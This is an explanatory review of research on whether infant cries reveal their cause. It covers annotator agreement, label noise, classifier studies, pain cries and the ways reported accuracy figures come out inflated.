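### Three annotators who share a cue

Three hypothetical annotators label a large set of cries as hungry (+1) or not hungry (−1). Half the cries come from hungry babies, and each annotator uses each label half the time. Any two annotators agree on 82% of the cries, so their labels have a correlation of 0.64. How accurate are the annotators?

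With this coding, the correlation between two sets of labels is just the average of their product. An annotator whose labels have correlation *a* with the truth is right with probability (1 + *a*)/2. If errors are independent given the truth, the correlation between annotators 1 and 2 is *a*₁*a*₂, and likewise for the other pairs. So

*a*₁*a*₂ = *a*₁*a*₃ = *a*₂*a*₃ = 0.64

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives *a*₁² = 0.64, and the same works for the other two annotators. Each therefore has a correlation of 0.8 with the truth and an accuracy of 90%, calculated without knowing any of the correct answers. The equations also allow −0.8 for all three, which would make them all wrong 90% of the time.

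Now suppose the annotators all know how long ago each baby was fed. They call the baby hungry if the gap was long and not hungry if it was short, and each departs from this rule on a random 10% of the cries. Suppose also that, among these babies, the length of the gap is unrelated to hunger. Each annotator's labels now have a correlation of 0.8 with whether the gap was long or short, and the labels of any two annotators still have a correlation of 0.64. All three agree on 73% of the cries, as before, and every other pattern of votes is equally common in the two cases. But the annotators are now right only 50% of the time, which is chance.

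In both cases, Dawid and Skene's method would estimate each annotator's accuracy at 90% and treat a unanimous label as 99.9% certain, but in the second case half of the unanimous labels would be wrong. Collecting a million more cries, or hiring a hundred more annotators who used the same rule, would only give a more precise estimate of how closely people follow the cue. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, because even unlimited data of this kind would not be enough to determine the right answer.

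The time since the last feed is surely related to hunger, so 50% is an extreme case. If the cue matched the truth for 75% of the babies, the annotators would be 70% accurate, and their labels would still agree as often as those of the 90% accurate annotators.

Annotators may rely on the same cues when they judge why a baby is crying. Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues mention time since feeding as one of the things that may help parents identify a cause. People who hear only a recording don't know when the baby last ate, but they may share an idea of what a hungry cry sounds like, perhaps from the same parenting book. Experimenters could test whether people use feeding time by playing the same clip to two groups and telling one that the baby ate twenty minutes ago and the other that it ate three hours ago. If the groups gave different answers, they would be relying on feeding time at least partly,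 though this wouldn't show how reliable that cue is in real life.

A model's output can likewise match its labels for poor reasons. In *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification*, Vasquez (2026) tested programs that assign subject labels to scientific documents. For fine-grained subjects, their Micro-F1 (an F1 score calculated over all the labels pooled together) was about 0.54 against labels from the routine indexing process and about 0.03 against independently checked labels. The programs had still learned something, because they could somewhat rank likely subjects above unlikely ones. But the higher score mostly measured how well they reproduced the indexing.

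High agreement is good evidence that annotators are responding to something in common, but it doesn't establish construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after.

### Adults who judged the same sounds

Annotators of infant sounds agree closely on whether a baby is in distress and how much. In *Variation in Everyday Maternal Sensitivity Predicts Infants' Real‐Time Physiological Regulation*, trained assistants marked every stretch of fussing or crying in 72 hours of audio, and their kappa was 0.85. They followed a written rule about how long a cry had to last and when to merge two cries, which would have helped them agree on where each cry began and ended.

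For *Zero-shot multimodal pain estimation via synthetic pain simulation and domain-invariant learning*, a newborn specialist, a nurse and an expert in coding facial expressions independently scored newborns' pain in 30-second video segments, using the same standard scale from 0 to 10. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.79. Raters who share a scale look for the same signs. If those signs also appear in babies who are angry or cold, all three raters will tend to overestimate pain together.

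Yoo, Buder and colleagues (2019), in *Acoustic Correlates and Adult Perceptions of Distress in Infant Speech-Like Vocalizations*, asked 39 adults to rate the distress in 42 sounds from seven babies in their first two months. Each adult rated every sound ten times on a slider from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged each listener's ten ratings of each sound and compared every pair of listeners. The mean correlation was 0.92, and the lowest was 0.78.

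This agreement is impressive, but the study's design favored it. Two of the researchers had picked the clearest examples of wails, whines and calm vowel-like sounds, and listeners can more easily agree on the order of very different sounds. Averaging ten ratings also removes much of the random variation in a single rating. Finally, correlation doesn't measure differences in how high listeners score overall, and one listener's average rating was 31 while another's was 65.

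The listeners were responding to the sound. Four acoustic features, including how long the sound lasted and how often the vocal folds changed their pattern of vibration, accounted for 84% of the variation in the sounds' average ratings. Individual listeners weighted the features differently, and 27 of the 39 changed how they used at least one feature during the half-hour task. They could still give similar ratings because some of the features tend to rise and fall together.

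Yoo and colleagues conclude that infants signal distress very reliably, but they didn't measure the babies' distress in any other way, so the 0.92 measures how similarly adults hear these sounds. Their conclusion is still plausible, since it would be odd if adults had evolved to hear wailing as distress when it wasn't. The listeners never had to say why a baby was upset.

Agreement about causes is much harder to find. *An evaluation of human perception for neonatal cry* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2013) tested whether caretakers could recognize hunger, pain, a wet diaper or something else from sound alone, using 315 newborn cries collected at a hospital in Kolkata. Reviews cite the study's 33.09% accuracy under Mukhopadhyay's name. That figure measures how often listeners matched the labels, not how often they agreed with each other. Two listeners who each scored 33% might have guessed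 separately or given identical answers based on the same false idea.

The same uncertainty applies to the Saint-Étienne experiments, in which adults did no better than chance at naming the causes of cries. The researchers have put their data online, so someone may be able to calculate how often people who heard the same cry gave the same answer. The researchers had earlier found that in 75% of cases, the parents' view of the cause matched the action that worked. This is also a kind of agreement, but both answers came from the same household, and a parent who suspects hunger will probably try feeding first.

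The ChatterBaby data allow a rough estimate of how often two annotators agree. Parga and colleagues had a caregiver and two listeners judge the fussy and hungry cries, and the three were not unanimous on 11.8% of them. If "fussy" and "hungry" were the only possible answers, one of the three pairs still agreed on each disputed cry. The average pair would then have agreed on about 92% of the cries, and with the two classes about equally common, kappa would be about 0.84.

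That is high agreement for a caregiver who was with the baby and two people who only heard the clip. They may have recognized hunger, but the hungry cries in this collection also tended to be more intense than the fussy ones, so all three may just have been calling the more upset babies hungry.

### Four sources of disagreement

Kappa and alpha combine all disagreement into one number, whether it arose because the clip was unclear or because the annotator was tired. Chew and colleagues borrow a method from psychology and survey research to separate these causes. They treat a label as a measurement with error, just as a person's answer to "how much television did you watch last week?" is an imperfect measurement of how much they actually watched.

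In their basic model, clip *j* has a true label μ*ⱼ*, and the error of annotator *i* on occasion *t* has three parts:

error = β*ⱼ* + ρ*ᵢ* + σ*ᵢⱼₜ*

Three terms add up to a value on a hidden scale, which a standard formula converts into the probability of a correct label. The first, β*ⱼ*, is the difficulty of the item, which is higher when a television half drowns out the cry. The second, ρ*ᵢ*, is the annotator's bias, such as a father's habit of attributing cries to hunger. The third, σ*ᵢⱼₜ*, is situational noise, since the same father may answer differently at three in the morning.

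A fourth part gives each annotator *i* a personal truth, μ*ⱼ* + δ*ᵢⱼ*, instead of one μ*ⱼ* for everyone. Here δ*ᵢⱼ* is a stable difference in how that person interprets the item. Annotators who interpret items in similar ways will consistently accept one another's labels, which Chew and colleagues call relational alignment.

They tested the model on VariErr, a dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators labelled each pair by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, the same four people judged all the labels and reasons without being told whose they were.

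The results depended heavily on what counted as an error. When the researchers treated the consensus as the truth, differences between items mattered most (standard deviation 0.74), followed by differences between annotators (0.30) and occasions (0.22). Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a wrong label, but some of that effect came from how the researchers chose those items, since they used the annotation patterns to identify them.

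They then counted a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it. By this definition, errors varied a great deal between annotators (1.19) and hardly at all between items (0.05). The odds of an error were about a third lower for ambiguous items. Annotators apparently still found their own answers to ambiguous questions reasonable, even when others disagreed.

Chew and colleagues test whether a task has one shared truth or several individual ones by modeling the probability that one person, the judge, accepts a label given by another, the labeler. They split the variation in acceptance among the items, the labelers, the judges and particular pairs of labeler and judge. If the items account for nearly all of it, some questions are hard for everyone and a single truth is a reasonable assumption. If stable differences between people and pairs account for most of it, individual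 truths fit better.

In VariErr, the variance was 0.94 for items, 1.16 for judges, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for labelers. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better, but these numbers support that only weakly. Their ideal profile for individual truths has labeler and pair variances far above the item variance, and here both are far below it. The large variance for judges could mean only that some people are stricter. In 4 of the 16 pairs, people judge their own labels, so a tendency to approve of one's own reasoning could account for some of the pair effect. A mixture seems the safer reading, and the researchers expect most tasks to be mixtures.

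Two annotators may agree consistently because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same examples. A test that finds such pairs therefore gives evidence about how annotators disagree, but it doesn't prove that several answers are right. If every annotator used the same bad cue, no pair would stand out, and the results would look like those of a task with one correct answer.

The method could still help show where labels for cries go wrong. A team would need several adults to label the same clips, and at least some of them to do it again weeks later. If most of the variation came from the clips, longer or cleaner recordings might help. If most of it came from the adults, the team would learn more from asking what each of them means by "fussy".

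### When disagreement is not a mistake

Some researchers object to treating disagreement as error. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty list seven "myths" of human annotation, including that every item has one correct interpretation, that disagreement is bad and that one expert is enough. They argue that disagreement carries information because it can show that a sentence is vague or that the available labels don't fit it.

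Barbara Plank gave this approach its usual name, human label variation, in 2022. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" or "noise" because more than one answer may be plausible. On this view, a majority vote discards data, so dataset builders should publish every annotator's label, train models to predict the whole spread of answers, and score them on how well they predict it.

The approach suits a task such as judging offensiveness well. Chew and colleagues give the example of the sentence "You're being ridiculous." One reader finds it offensive and another doesn't, and each would answer the same way next week. There is no hidden record that would prove either of them wrong. If 40% of readers are offended, that percentage is worth knowing, although it depends on who the readers are. Much the same is true when people say which of two chatbot answers they prefer.

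There may be a fact about why a baby is crying that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If six of ten adults say "hungry" and four say "tired", that doesn't mean the baby has a 60% chance of being hungry, because the 60% only describes the adults' answers. All ten could be wrong, for instance if the baby is crying because a hair is wrapped tightly around its toe.

People revise their opinions about why a baby is crying in response to what happens next. A parent who says "hungry" and then sees the baby refuse the breast will usually try another explanation. Someone who finds a remark offensive has no comparable reason to change their mind. This difference remains even if, as defenders of label variation could reply, nobody has access to the actual cause of a cry and a dataset can contain only opinions.

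Even so, part of the disagreement about cries is the kind of variation Plank describes. Adults can disagree about where fussing ends and crying begins, or about whether to label a cold baby's cry "discomfort". In 14 of Wu's conflicting groups, the labels are "cold or hot" and "discomfort", which hardly contradict each other.

Keeping every answer is also useful in practice. If the graded signal hypothesis is right, people who hear only the recording cannot recognize the cause of the cry. Unless they share a misleading cue, their answers should split roughly according to how common they think each need is. A dataset with all their answers would show that split, while a majority vote would replace it with one definite cause for each cry.

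## Testing whether the signal carries the state

Better labels and more annotators can help a cry classifier only if the sound of a cry contains information about its cause. If it doesn't, no model can recover the cause from a recording, no matter how large the model is or how many cries it trains on.

This limit follows from what statistical independence means. The sound and the cause are independent if hearing a cry never changes the probability of any cause:

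P(cause | sound) = P(cause)

Suppose hunger causes 40% of cries, loneliness 35% and discomfort 25%. If a cry's sound is independent of its cause, hearing the cry doesn't change these probabilities, so no program can do better than answering "hunger" every time, which is right 40% of the time. If sound and cause are related, the best possible program picks the most probable cause for each sound, and its accuracy is the average, over all cries, of the largest P(cause | sound). Processing the recording can't raise this maximum because it adds no information about the cause, but it can lower it by discarding parts of the sound that are related to the cause.

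A success is therefore much stronger evidence than a failure. If a program reliably named the true causes of cries from babies it hadn't heard before, that would prove the cries carry this information. A program that fails may just be using the wrong features.

A test can also miss a code that differs from baby to baby. Anna's cries might be high when she is hungry and low when she is lonely, while Ben's are the reverse. In their pooled recordings, a high cry is then as likely to mean hunger as loneliness, so pitch and cause look independent. But a listener who knows which baby is crying can always tell the cause from the pitch. Parents who say they have learned their own baby's cries are claiming something like this, and pooled recordings can't refute them.

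### Cry types or degrees of distress

If cries come in discrete types, a hungry baby sounds different from a lonely baby who is just as upset. According to the graded signal hypothesis, the cries of two equally upset babies don't differ by cause.

Under the graded signal hypothesis, a cry's sound can still help predict its cause, because some causes may upset babies more than others. Suppose three causes are equally common, every cry is either intense or mild, and 70% of hunger cries, 50% of discomfort cries and 30% of isolation cries are intense. A program that labels every intense cry "hunger" and every mild one "isolation" is right about 70% of the hunger cries, 70% of the isolation cries and none of the discomfort cries. Its accuracy is 46.7%, well above the chance level of 33.3%, although it detects only intensity.

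So a score somewhat above chance fits both hypotheses. To tell them apart, researchers need cries that have different causes but express the same level of distress.

The early listener studies that favored discrete types rarely controlled for how upset the baby sounded. Wasz-Höckert's group tested adults on 24 sounds, six each of birth, pain, hunger and pleasure. Babies making pleasure sounds aren't distressed, so listeners could have told at least some of the types apart by level of distress alone. According to Brennan, a phonetician chose the hunger and pleasure sounds as representative of the group's recordings, which probably made these types more distinct than they would be at home. Berry got similar results in 1975 with children as listeners, but 15 of the sounds were the same, so the study adds little evidence about other babies.

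*Mothers' and non-mothers' identification of infant cries* tested 36 mothers and 32 other women on identifying hunger, pain and pleasure cries, and the mothers did better. These situations range from no distress to a lot of it. When Müller and colleagues tested mothers on cries from pain, hunger and startle, which are all unpleasant, the mothers generally failed to identify the cause.

Brennan's own results suggest that the cries vary along a scale more than they fall into distinct types. He had 39 mothers rate the 24 sounds on 50 pairs of opposite adjectives and concluded that the cries differ mainly in how intense and unpleasant they are. *Perceptual dimensions of infant cry signals* (1983), which reports ratings of this kind, found three groups: hunger, pleasure, and pain together with birth. Pain cries and birth cries have very different causes, but both presumably come from extreme experiences.

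In the 1960s, the psychiatrist Peter Wolff tested mothers' reactions to recorded cries played while they were in the next room. *Maternal unresponsiveness and infant crying* (Hubbard and van IJzendoorn, 1987) reports that almost every mother came quickly and anxiously to a pain cry, while reactions to a hunger cry followed no fixed pattern. When Wolff cut the long outward breath from the pain cry, mothers were less anxious. The cause of the cry was the same in both versions, so the mothers must have been reacting at least partly to that feature of the sound.

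In *Infant crying and adults' anticipated caregiving responses* (Wood and Gustafson, 2001), 34 adults signaled when they would respond to a crying baby. They waited longer with cries they had earlier rated as less distressed, and several acoustic features correlated with both the ratings and the waiting times. Soltis (2004) reviewed the evidence in *The signal functions of early infant crying* and found no strong support for acoustically distinct types of cry, though he thought cries might work as a graded signal.

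The most relevant comparison is between cries of similar intensity. Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues cite earlier research in which parents could tell pain from mild discomfort but did much worse when the cries expressed similar levels of distress. The graded signal hypothesis predicts this pattern.

### Cries from 24 homes

Their own study is the most thorough test so far of whether everyday cries reveal their cause. They recorded about 3,600 hours of audio from the 24 babies, at up to four ages between 15 days and 3.5 months. They extracted 3,308 bouts of crying and kept the 676 with little or no background noise. Software cut these bouts into separate cries and removed grunts and coughs. The researchers then dropped the cries that parents couldn't explain and the few they attributed to pain or other rare causes.

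This left 39,201 cries with an average length of 0.86 seconds. The action that stopped the crying determined the label, giving 15,609 cries labeled isolation, 13,095 labeled hunger and 10,497 labeled discomfort. Every cry in a bout has the same label, and there were at most 676 bouts, so the labels come from at most 676 separate decisions about cause, each covering at least 58 cries on average.

The researchers described each cry by ten features, including its length, pitch, variation in pitch and roughness. They used a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. They trained it on about two-thirds of the data and tested it on the rest, with no recording session in both sets. Otherwise, the program could have matched a test cry to a training cry by shared background noise, such as the hum of a heater.

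They repeated this 100 times with different random splits of the data and reported the median accuracy. They also played some of the cries to two groups of adults.

| Task | Who or what answered | Accuracy | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the cry | Random forest | 36% | 33.3% |
| Cause, using the parents' belief as the label | Random forest | 35% | 33.3% |
| Cause, with the baby's identity as an extra input | Random forest | 43% | 33.3% |
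| Cause, training and testing on one baby | Random forest | 38% | 33.3% |
| Which of four ages | Random forest | 40% | 25% |
| Which of 24 babies | Random forest | 28% | 4.2% |
| Cause, after rating the same baby's cries | 146 adults | 34.8% | 33.3% |
| Cause, after practice with feedback | 102 adults | 35.4% | 33.3% |

A program that always answered "isolation" would have been right for about 39.8% of the 39,201 cries, which is better than the random forest's 36%. But the researchers balanced the causes during training so that the random forest wouldn't favor common answers. A program that ignores the sound and gives each of the three answers equally often would be right 33.3% of the time, whatever the mix of causes in the test.

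The result for identity shows that the method can detect differences between cries. With the same ten features and the same separation of sessions, the random forest picked the right baby almost seven times as often as chance. Cries too noisy to analyze, or a broken program, would have given a poor result for identity as well as for cause. The method may still have missed some differences between hunger and isolation, since the features that identify a baby may not be the ones that would identify a cause.

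Adding the baby's identity raised the accuracy for causes to 43%, but knowing the baby helps even if the sound contributes nothing. If most of Anna's cries in the data are labeled "hunger," a program does well by answering "hunger" whenever Anna cries. To test for private codes such as Anna's and Ben's, the researchers also trained the program on one baby at a time. The average accuracy was 38% on that baby's other sessions and 34% on other babies. The 95% interval for the same baby ran from 17% to 65%, so the data can't rule out that a few babies have a useful code of their own.

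The researchers also looked for groups of babies that shared a code. If such groups existed, two babies with similar hunger cries should also have similar cries of discomfort or isolation. But how similar two babies' cries were in one situation was almost unrelated to how similar they were in another, with a strongest correlation of 0.06.

The adults had a good opportunity to learn. Each heard cries from only one baby, a boy aged six weeks. In the second experiment, they labeled 69 of his cries and got the "correct" answer after each one, then labeled 30 new ones. Parents did no better than other adults. Women in the second experiment scored about four percentage points higher than men, perhaps because more of the childless women than the childless men had experience with babies.

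### Could bad labels explain the result?

Some of the labels used to score the random forest were wrong, so its 36% score may understate how often it found the true cause of a cry. We can calculate the difference with a little algebra.

Let *a* be the program's true accuracy and *q* the probability that a label is correct. The program's answer matches the label if both are right, which happens with probability *aq*. It also matches if both are wrong in the same way. With three causes there are two wrong answers, so if the errors are unrelated and fall evenly on both, the program and the label choose the same wrong answer half the time that both are wrong. This gives

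score = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)/2

If 75% of the labels are correct (*q* = 0.75), a perfect program would score 75%. A score of 36% implies that 0.36 = 0.75*a* + 0.125(1 − *a*), so the program's true accuracy, *a*, is about 38%. In 95% of the 100 runs, the score was between 33% and 38%, which corresponds to a true accuracy between about 33% and 41%. Label errors at this rate would therefore lower the program's score only slightly.

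The formula can be rearranged to show what happens with worse labels:

score − 1/3 = (*a* − 1/3) × (3*q* − 1)/2

Label errors reduce the program's lead over chance to (3*q* − 1)/2 of what it would be without them. This fraction is 0.625 when *q* = 0.75, 0.25 when *q* = 0.5, and zero when *q* = 1/3.

| Share of labels that are correct (*q*) | True accuracy implied by a score of 36% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 36% |
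| 75% | 38% |
| 60% | 40% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 40% | 60% |
| 36% | 100% |

The parents' belief matched the action that stopped the crying in 75% of cases. This figure can't be used directly as *q* because it measures agreement between two proxies, and either can be wrong. If both were equally accurate and made unrelated errors, they would have to be about 86% accurate to agree that often, so 75% would be too low. But if parents usually tried the remedy for the cause they suspected, and most remedies worked for most cries, the two could agree 75% of the time even if both were much less accurate than that.

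Another of Wolff's experiments, which Hubbard and van IJzendoorn also describe, shows how this could happen. He asked caregivers to change the diapers of nine crying babies, but half the time they put the wet diaper back on. These babies stopped crying as quickly as the ones who got a dry diaper. Wolff kept the babies equally warm, so the attention and handling seem to have calmed them. The Saint-Étienne rule would label a cry "discomfort" if a diaper change stopped it, though "isolation" might have been more accurate. Nine babies are too few to estimate *q*, but the experiment gives a specific reason to doubt the boundary between these two labels.

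If *q* is near one third, the labels are about as good as random ones. A perfect program and a useless one would then both score about 33%, so we couldn't use the Saint-Étienne result to judge whether cries reveal their cause, or use the same labels to show that a classifier works. If *q* were 40%, a program that always found the true cause would score 40%. If another program scored 90% against those labels, most of its success would have to come from something other than the cause.

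A score of 36% would be evidence of a strong signal only if *q* were around 40% or lower. Labels that bad seem unlikely, since parents tend to feed babies who haven't eaten for a while and are therefore more likely to be hungry. Even if *q* were 40%, an error of one percentage point in the score would change the implied accuracy by ten points. The formula also assumes that label errors don't depend on the sound. If parents feed babies who cry loudly and cuddle those who whimper, a program can predict the labels without detecting either hunger or loneliness, so even the small lead over chance may overstate how well it detects the baby's state.

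### What the ten features could have missed

The more serious objections concern the sound itself. A cry lasting less than a second contains little of the rhythm and melody of a whole bout, and none of the pauses. Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues say that these features could encode the cause. They also couldn't measure loudness, because the distance between the baby and the microphone varied from one to four meters. This omission matters if cries express degrees of distress.

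The researchers tested only one kind of classifier on these features. They had recordings from only 12 babies at 3.5 months, and they think older babies' cries might be more informative. Selecting clean audio may also have affected the results. Parents' voices were a common source of noise, so bouts during which a parent was already talking to the baby were more likely to be excluded.

Some of the same researchers addressed several of these objections in *Speech transformer models for extracting information from baby cries*. They used 2,024 recordings from 23 of the babies, averaging 51 seconds each, and five large models already trained on speech or other audio. Each model turned a recording into a long list of numbers, and a random forest learned to predict the cause from those numbers. Each time, the researchers trained on all the babies but one and tested on the one left out.

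The five models scored between 41% and 46%. The researchers counted a score as better than chance only if it was still above 33.3% after they subtracted the standard deviation between babies, and two models passed, with 43% and 46%. This rule is quite strict, because a standard deviation of about 8 points across 23 babies gives a standard error of about 1.7 points, so even 41% is unlikely to be luck. Some of the margin over chance could come from models favoring a common cause, though the researchers added synthetic examples of the rarer ones to discourage that.

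So whole bouts seem to contain something that the ten features did not capture. The researchers had not expected this, and they suspect that the three causes involve somewhat different levels of distress. In the example with invented numbers, a program that could detect only whether a cry was intense or mild reached 46.7%, so such differences are enough to produce this level of accuracy. The researchers could test this explanation by matching the recordings for distress, perhaps using listeners' ratings, and running the models again. If accuracy fell to chance, distress would explain the result, but if it stayed at 46%, the case for discrete types would be much stronger.

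The method still discarded some information. The researchers averaged each model's output over the whole recording, which could have erased a code that depended on the order of sounds.

On Donate-a-Cry, the same models predicted the cause with 84% to 86% accuracy. Always answering "hungry" would do about as well, so this isn't necessarily a better result than the 46%. The researchers also consider their Donate-a-Cry result unreliable because nobody knows which recordings come from the same baby.

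### Pain

Vaccination cries provide a better test because their labels are based on a known event. Researchers usually compare these cries with milder ones from bathing or dressing.

Pain and discomfort cries differ in sound. In *Pain cues override identity cues in baby cries*, Corvin, Fauchon and colleagues (2024) compared recordings of both from 22 two-month-old babies. The pain cries, recorded during vaccination, were noisier and less stable in pitch, though their average pitch was not significantly higher. They also sounded more alike from baby to baby. A program trained to identify which of 18 babies was crying gave the right baby an average probability of 42% for discomfort cries and only 14% for pain cries, compared with 5.6% by chance. The program had fewer pain cries to learn from, which may account for some of the gap. Still, if pain makes different babies sound more alike, a pain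 detector has a better chance of working on a baby whose cries were not in its training data.

Much of the roughness comes from nonlinear phenomena, which are irregularities in how the vocal folds vibrate. The pitch may suddenly jump, for example, as it does in a teenage boy's breaking voice. In the harshest kind, called chaos, the vibration has no regular pattern. *Nonlinear acoustic phenomena affect the perception of pain in human baby cries* (Corvin, Massenet and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,085 cries from 24 babies. It found at least one such irregularity in 84% of the cries made when the needle went in, 83% of those made a few seconds later, and 71% of the bath cries.

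The difference is real but too small to identify pain on its own. In a set of cries split evenly between the moment of injection and baths, hearing an irregularity would raise the probability of pain from 50% to only about 54%. Chaos is more informative because it was about 22 percentage points more common at the moment of injection than in the bath.

The researchers then showed that these irregularities make adults hear more pain. They created synthetic copies of ten bath cries and added one type of irregularity at a time, leaving the rest of the sound unchanged. Eighty adults rated the results from 0 (no pain or distress) to 100 (the worst pain imaginable). Adding chaos raised the ratings by 13 points among parents and 9 among people with no experience of babies. Because the changes affected only the sound and not any baby's pain, this experiment tests what listeners infer from a cry.

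Listeners need experience to use these cues well. Neuroscience News (2022) describes an experiment in which adults heard eight discomfort cries from one baby over a couple of days, then had to tell discomfort cries from vaccination cries. UConn's *Can Adults Tell When a Baby is Crying in Pain?* reports that adults who had never cared for babies were right 53.4% of the time, no better than chance. Parents of children under two were right 71.2% of the time with the familiar baby and 64.2% with a baby they had never heard. Professional caregivers did about as well with the familiar baby, at 71.1%, but their skill didn't transfer well to a new one. Scimex's *Older people are just as good at interpreting a baby's cry* describes a later study of 309 adults aged 20 to 84, who were right 61.4% of the time overall. Parenting experience improved accuracy in that study too.

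The inexperienced adults performed at chance although the recordings contained information that others could use, so listeners' failure to distinguish cries doesn't show that the cries lack information. The adults who couldn't tell hunger from isolation might have succeeded with more practice. But many of them were parents, and being a parent made no difference in that experiment.

The speech models also did better on pain, with 68% to 80% accuracy on a set of recordings from 25 babies. The baseline for comparison may be higher than 50%, however. In the similar set that Corvin and colleagues used to study irregularities, 210 of the 304 recordings were bath cries, so always answering "discomfort" would have been 69% accurate. On a second set, with only two cries per baby, none of the models was reliably better than chance.

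Another problem with the comparison is that the babies in the 2024 study had their baths at home and their vaccinations at a doctor's office, so a classifier might learn to recognize the room. The synthetic cries avoid this problem for human listeners, but they don't show which cues a classifier uses.

Even a perfect pain detector wouldn't prove that pain has its own type of cry, because a needle differs from a bath in intensity as well as cause. The researchers describe the irregularities as part of a graded signal. A better comparison would use babies who are just as upset for another reason. Wolff came close when he recorded babies after repeatedly offering them a pacifier and taking it away. Their cries resembled pain cries but lacked the long outward breath. Mothers responded to these cries as quickly as they did to the pain cry from which he had cut that breath. The long breath might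 be specific to pain, or it might appear whenever a baby is upset enough.

### How parents can still be right

Even if the sound reveals almost nothing about the cause, parents can often work it out by combining other clues.

Suppose hunger, discomfort and isolation are equally likely, and the sound doesn't favor any of them. Suppose also that the last feed was long ago for 80% of hunger cries and for 20% of the cries from each other cause. A parent who knows that the last feed was long ago can raise the probability of hunger from 33% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2), or 67%.

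The parent then sees the baby turning its head to look for the breast. Suppose this happens in 70% of hunger cries and 10% of the others, regardless of the time since the last feed. The probability of hunger is now 0.56/(0.56 + 0.02 + 0.02), or 93%. The parent is very likely right, and may sincerely believe they heard a "hungry cry," because the cry always comes together with the other two cues, the time since the last feed and the baby's head movements.

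A parent can still learn from the sound that something is wrong, and perhaps how urgent it is. Wood and Gustafson found that adults who were told the baby needed sleep waited longer before responding. In a second study, with 50 adults, the same kind of information didn't change how distressed they thought the baby sounded. They could hear a baby as very upset and still decide to give it a few minutes to fall asleep, but a program with only the recording has no basis for that decision.

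## How accuracy figures come out too high

Two recent papers report very different results on how well a computer can tell why a baby is crying. *Domain-Agnostic Causal-Aware Audio Transformer for Infant Cry Classification* (Owino, Kasamani and colleagues, 2025) reports 97.6% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.941 for its model, DACH-TIC. In August 2026, Wu tested four widely used audio models on Donate-a-Cry, one of the two collections used to produce DACH-TIC's score, and the best had a macro-F1 of 0.318.

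The papers don't directly contradict each other. DACH-TIC's data also included Baby Chillanto, and its builders trained the whole network on cries. Wu combined belly pain and discomfort into one class and used frozen encoders, which are models trained on other audio and then left unchanged. They turn each recording into a list of numbers, and only a simple classifier learns from the cry labels. These differences could explain part of the gap, but several common mistakes can also produce a score like DACH-TIC's from a model that has learned nothing about why babies cry.

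### What the 97.6% rests on

DACH-TIC takes as input a picture of how loud each frequency is at each moment. Owino and colleagues mixed recorded background noise into the cries and changed the cries' pitch and loudness, then trained the network to give the same answer for each original cry and its altered version. They also penalized the network for keeping information about the recording environment.

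The team tested the model by stratified five-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into five parts with the same mix of classes, then trained on four parts and tested on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been the test set once. The paper doesn't say how many clips each class had, or whether all the recordings of one baby stayed in the same part. It says that the test set contained altered clips, but not whether the team altered them before or after dividing the data.

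Even the list of classes is uncertain, because the description of the data has discomfort where the table of F1 scores has pain. If the classes did include pain, a network could separate it from burping by recognizing which collection a clip came from, since only Baby Chillanto has a class called "pain" and only Donate-a-Cry has burping, belly pain and tired. The penalty should discourage this, but Owino and colleagues don't report how well the trained network could still tell the collections apart.

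The paper gives a confidence interval of 96.8% to 98.4% for the accuracy. An ordinary 95% interval that narrow requires about 1,400 independent test clips, but the two collections together have only 999 original clips with a label the paper lists. If the interval is ordinary, the team probably counted altered copies of clips as new cries.

The accuracy is also hard to square with the F1 scores. For each class, let *TP* be the number of clips the program labels correctly, *n* the number that carry the label, and *m* the number to which the program gives it. Then F1 = 2*TP*/(*n* + *m*). Added up over all classes, the *n*s come to the total number of clips, *N*, and so do the *m*s. Therefore

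accuracy = sum of *TP*/*N* = sum of F1 × (*n* + *m*)/2*N*

The weights (*n* + *m*)/2*N* add up to 1, so accuracy is a weighted average of the class F1 scores and can't exceed the highest of them. DACH-TIC's highest F1 score is 0.95, but its reported accuracy is 97.6%. Averaging over five folds could create a small discrepancy. Or the team may have scored each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so that a wrong answer was scored as wrong for two classes and right for the other three. With five classes, an ordinary accuracy of 94% would then become 97.6%. But the same method would give the runner-up, HTS-AT, about 96.8%, and the paper reports 94.2%, so DACH-TIC's figure remains unexplained.

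DACH-TIC may still be a good model, but the paper doesn't contain enough detail to rule out the problems below, which are easier to see in other work.

### Always answering "hungry"

On Donate-a-Cry, always answering "hungry" gives 83.6% accuracy but a macro-F1 of about 0.18. The five models in *Speech transformer models for extracting information from baby cries* reach similar accuracy, which is therefore weak evidence that they learned anything beyond which label is most common.

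With Wu's four classes, always answering "hungry" gives a macro-F1 of 0.228. Two of the four encoders scored lower, WavLM at 0.205 and CLAP at 0.219. A simpler program using 252 hand-designed measurements of the sound scored 0.271, about the same as the encoder AST (0.273).

Class imbalance is the easiest problem to detect, since anyone with the class counts can work out the accuracy of a program that ignores the sound and always guesses the most common class. Imbalance can't explain DACH-TIC's result, because the F1 was above 0.92 for every class in the table.

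### Pieces of one cry in training and test

Leakage is information shared between training and test data that lets a model score higher without learning the target. In the simplest form, the same recording appears in both sets, and this is common well beyond cry research. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examined the UCR archive, a standard collection of 128 datasets for classifying series of measurements made over time. In 41 of them, the test set was not independent of the training set. In 17 of those 41, at least one test series was an exact copy of a training series, and in one dataset, PowerCons, 37% of the test series were exact copies.

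Baby Chillanto is prone to a less obvious version of the problem because it consists of one-second pieces of cries. Gorin, Subakan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Self-supervised learning for infant cry analysis* that one baby's cries are generally quite similar, so randomly dividing the pieces between training and test sets may exaggerate performance. They also note that the collection includes only six babies with asphyxia, a dangerous lack of oxygen around birth.

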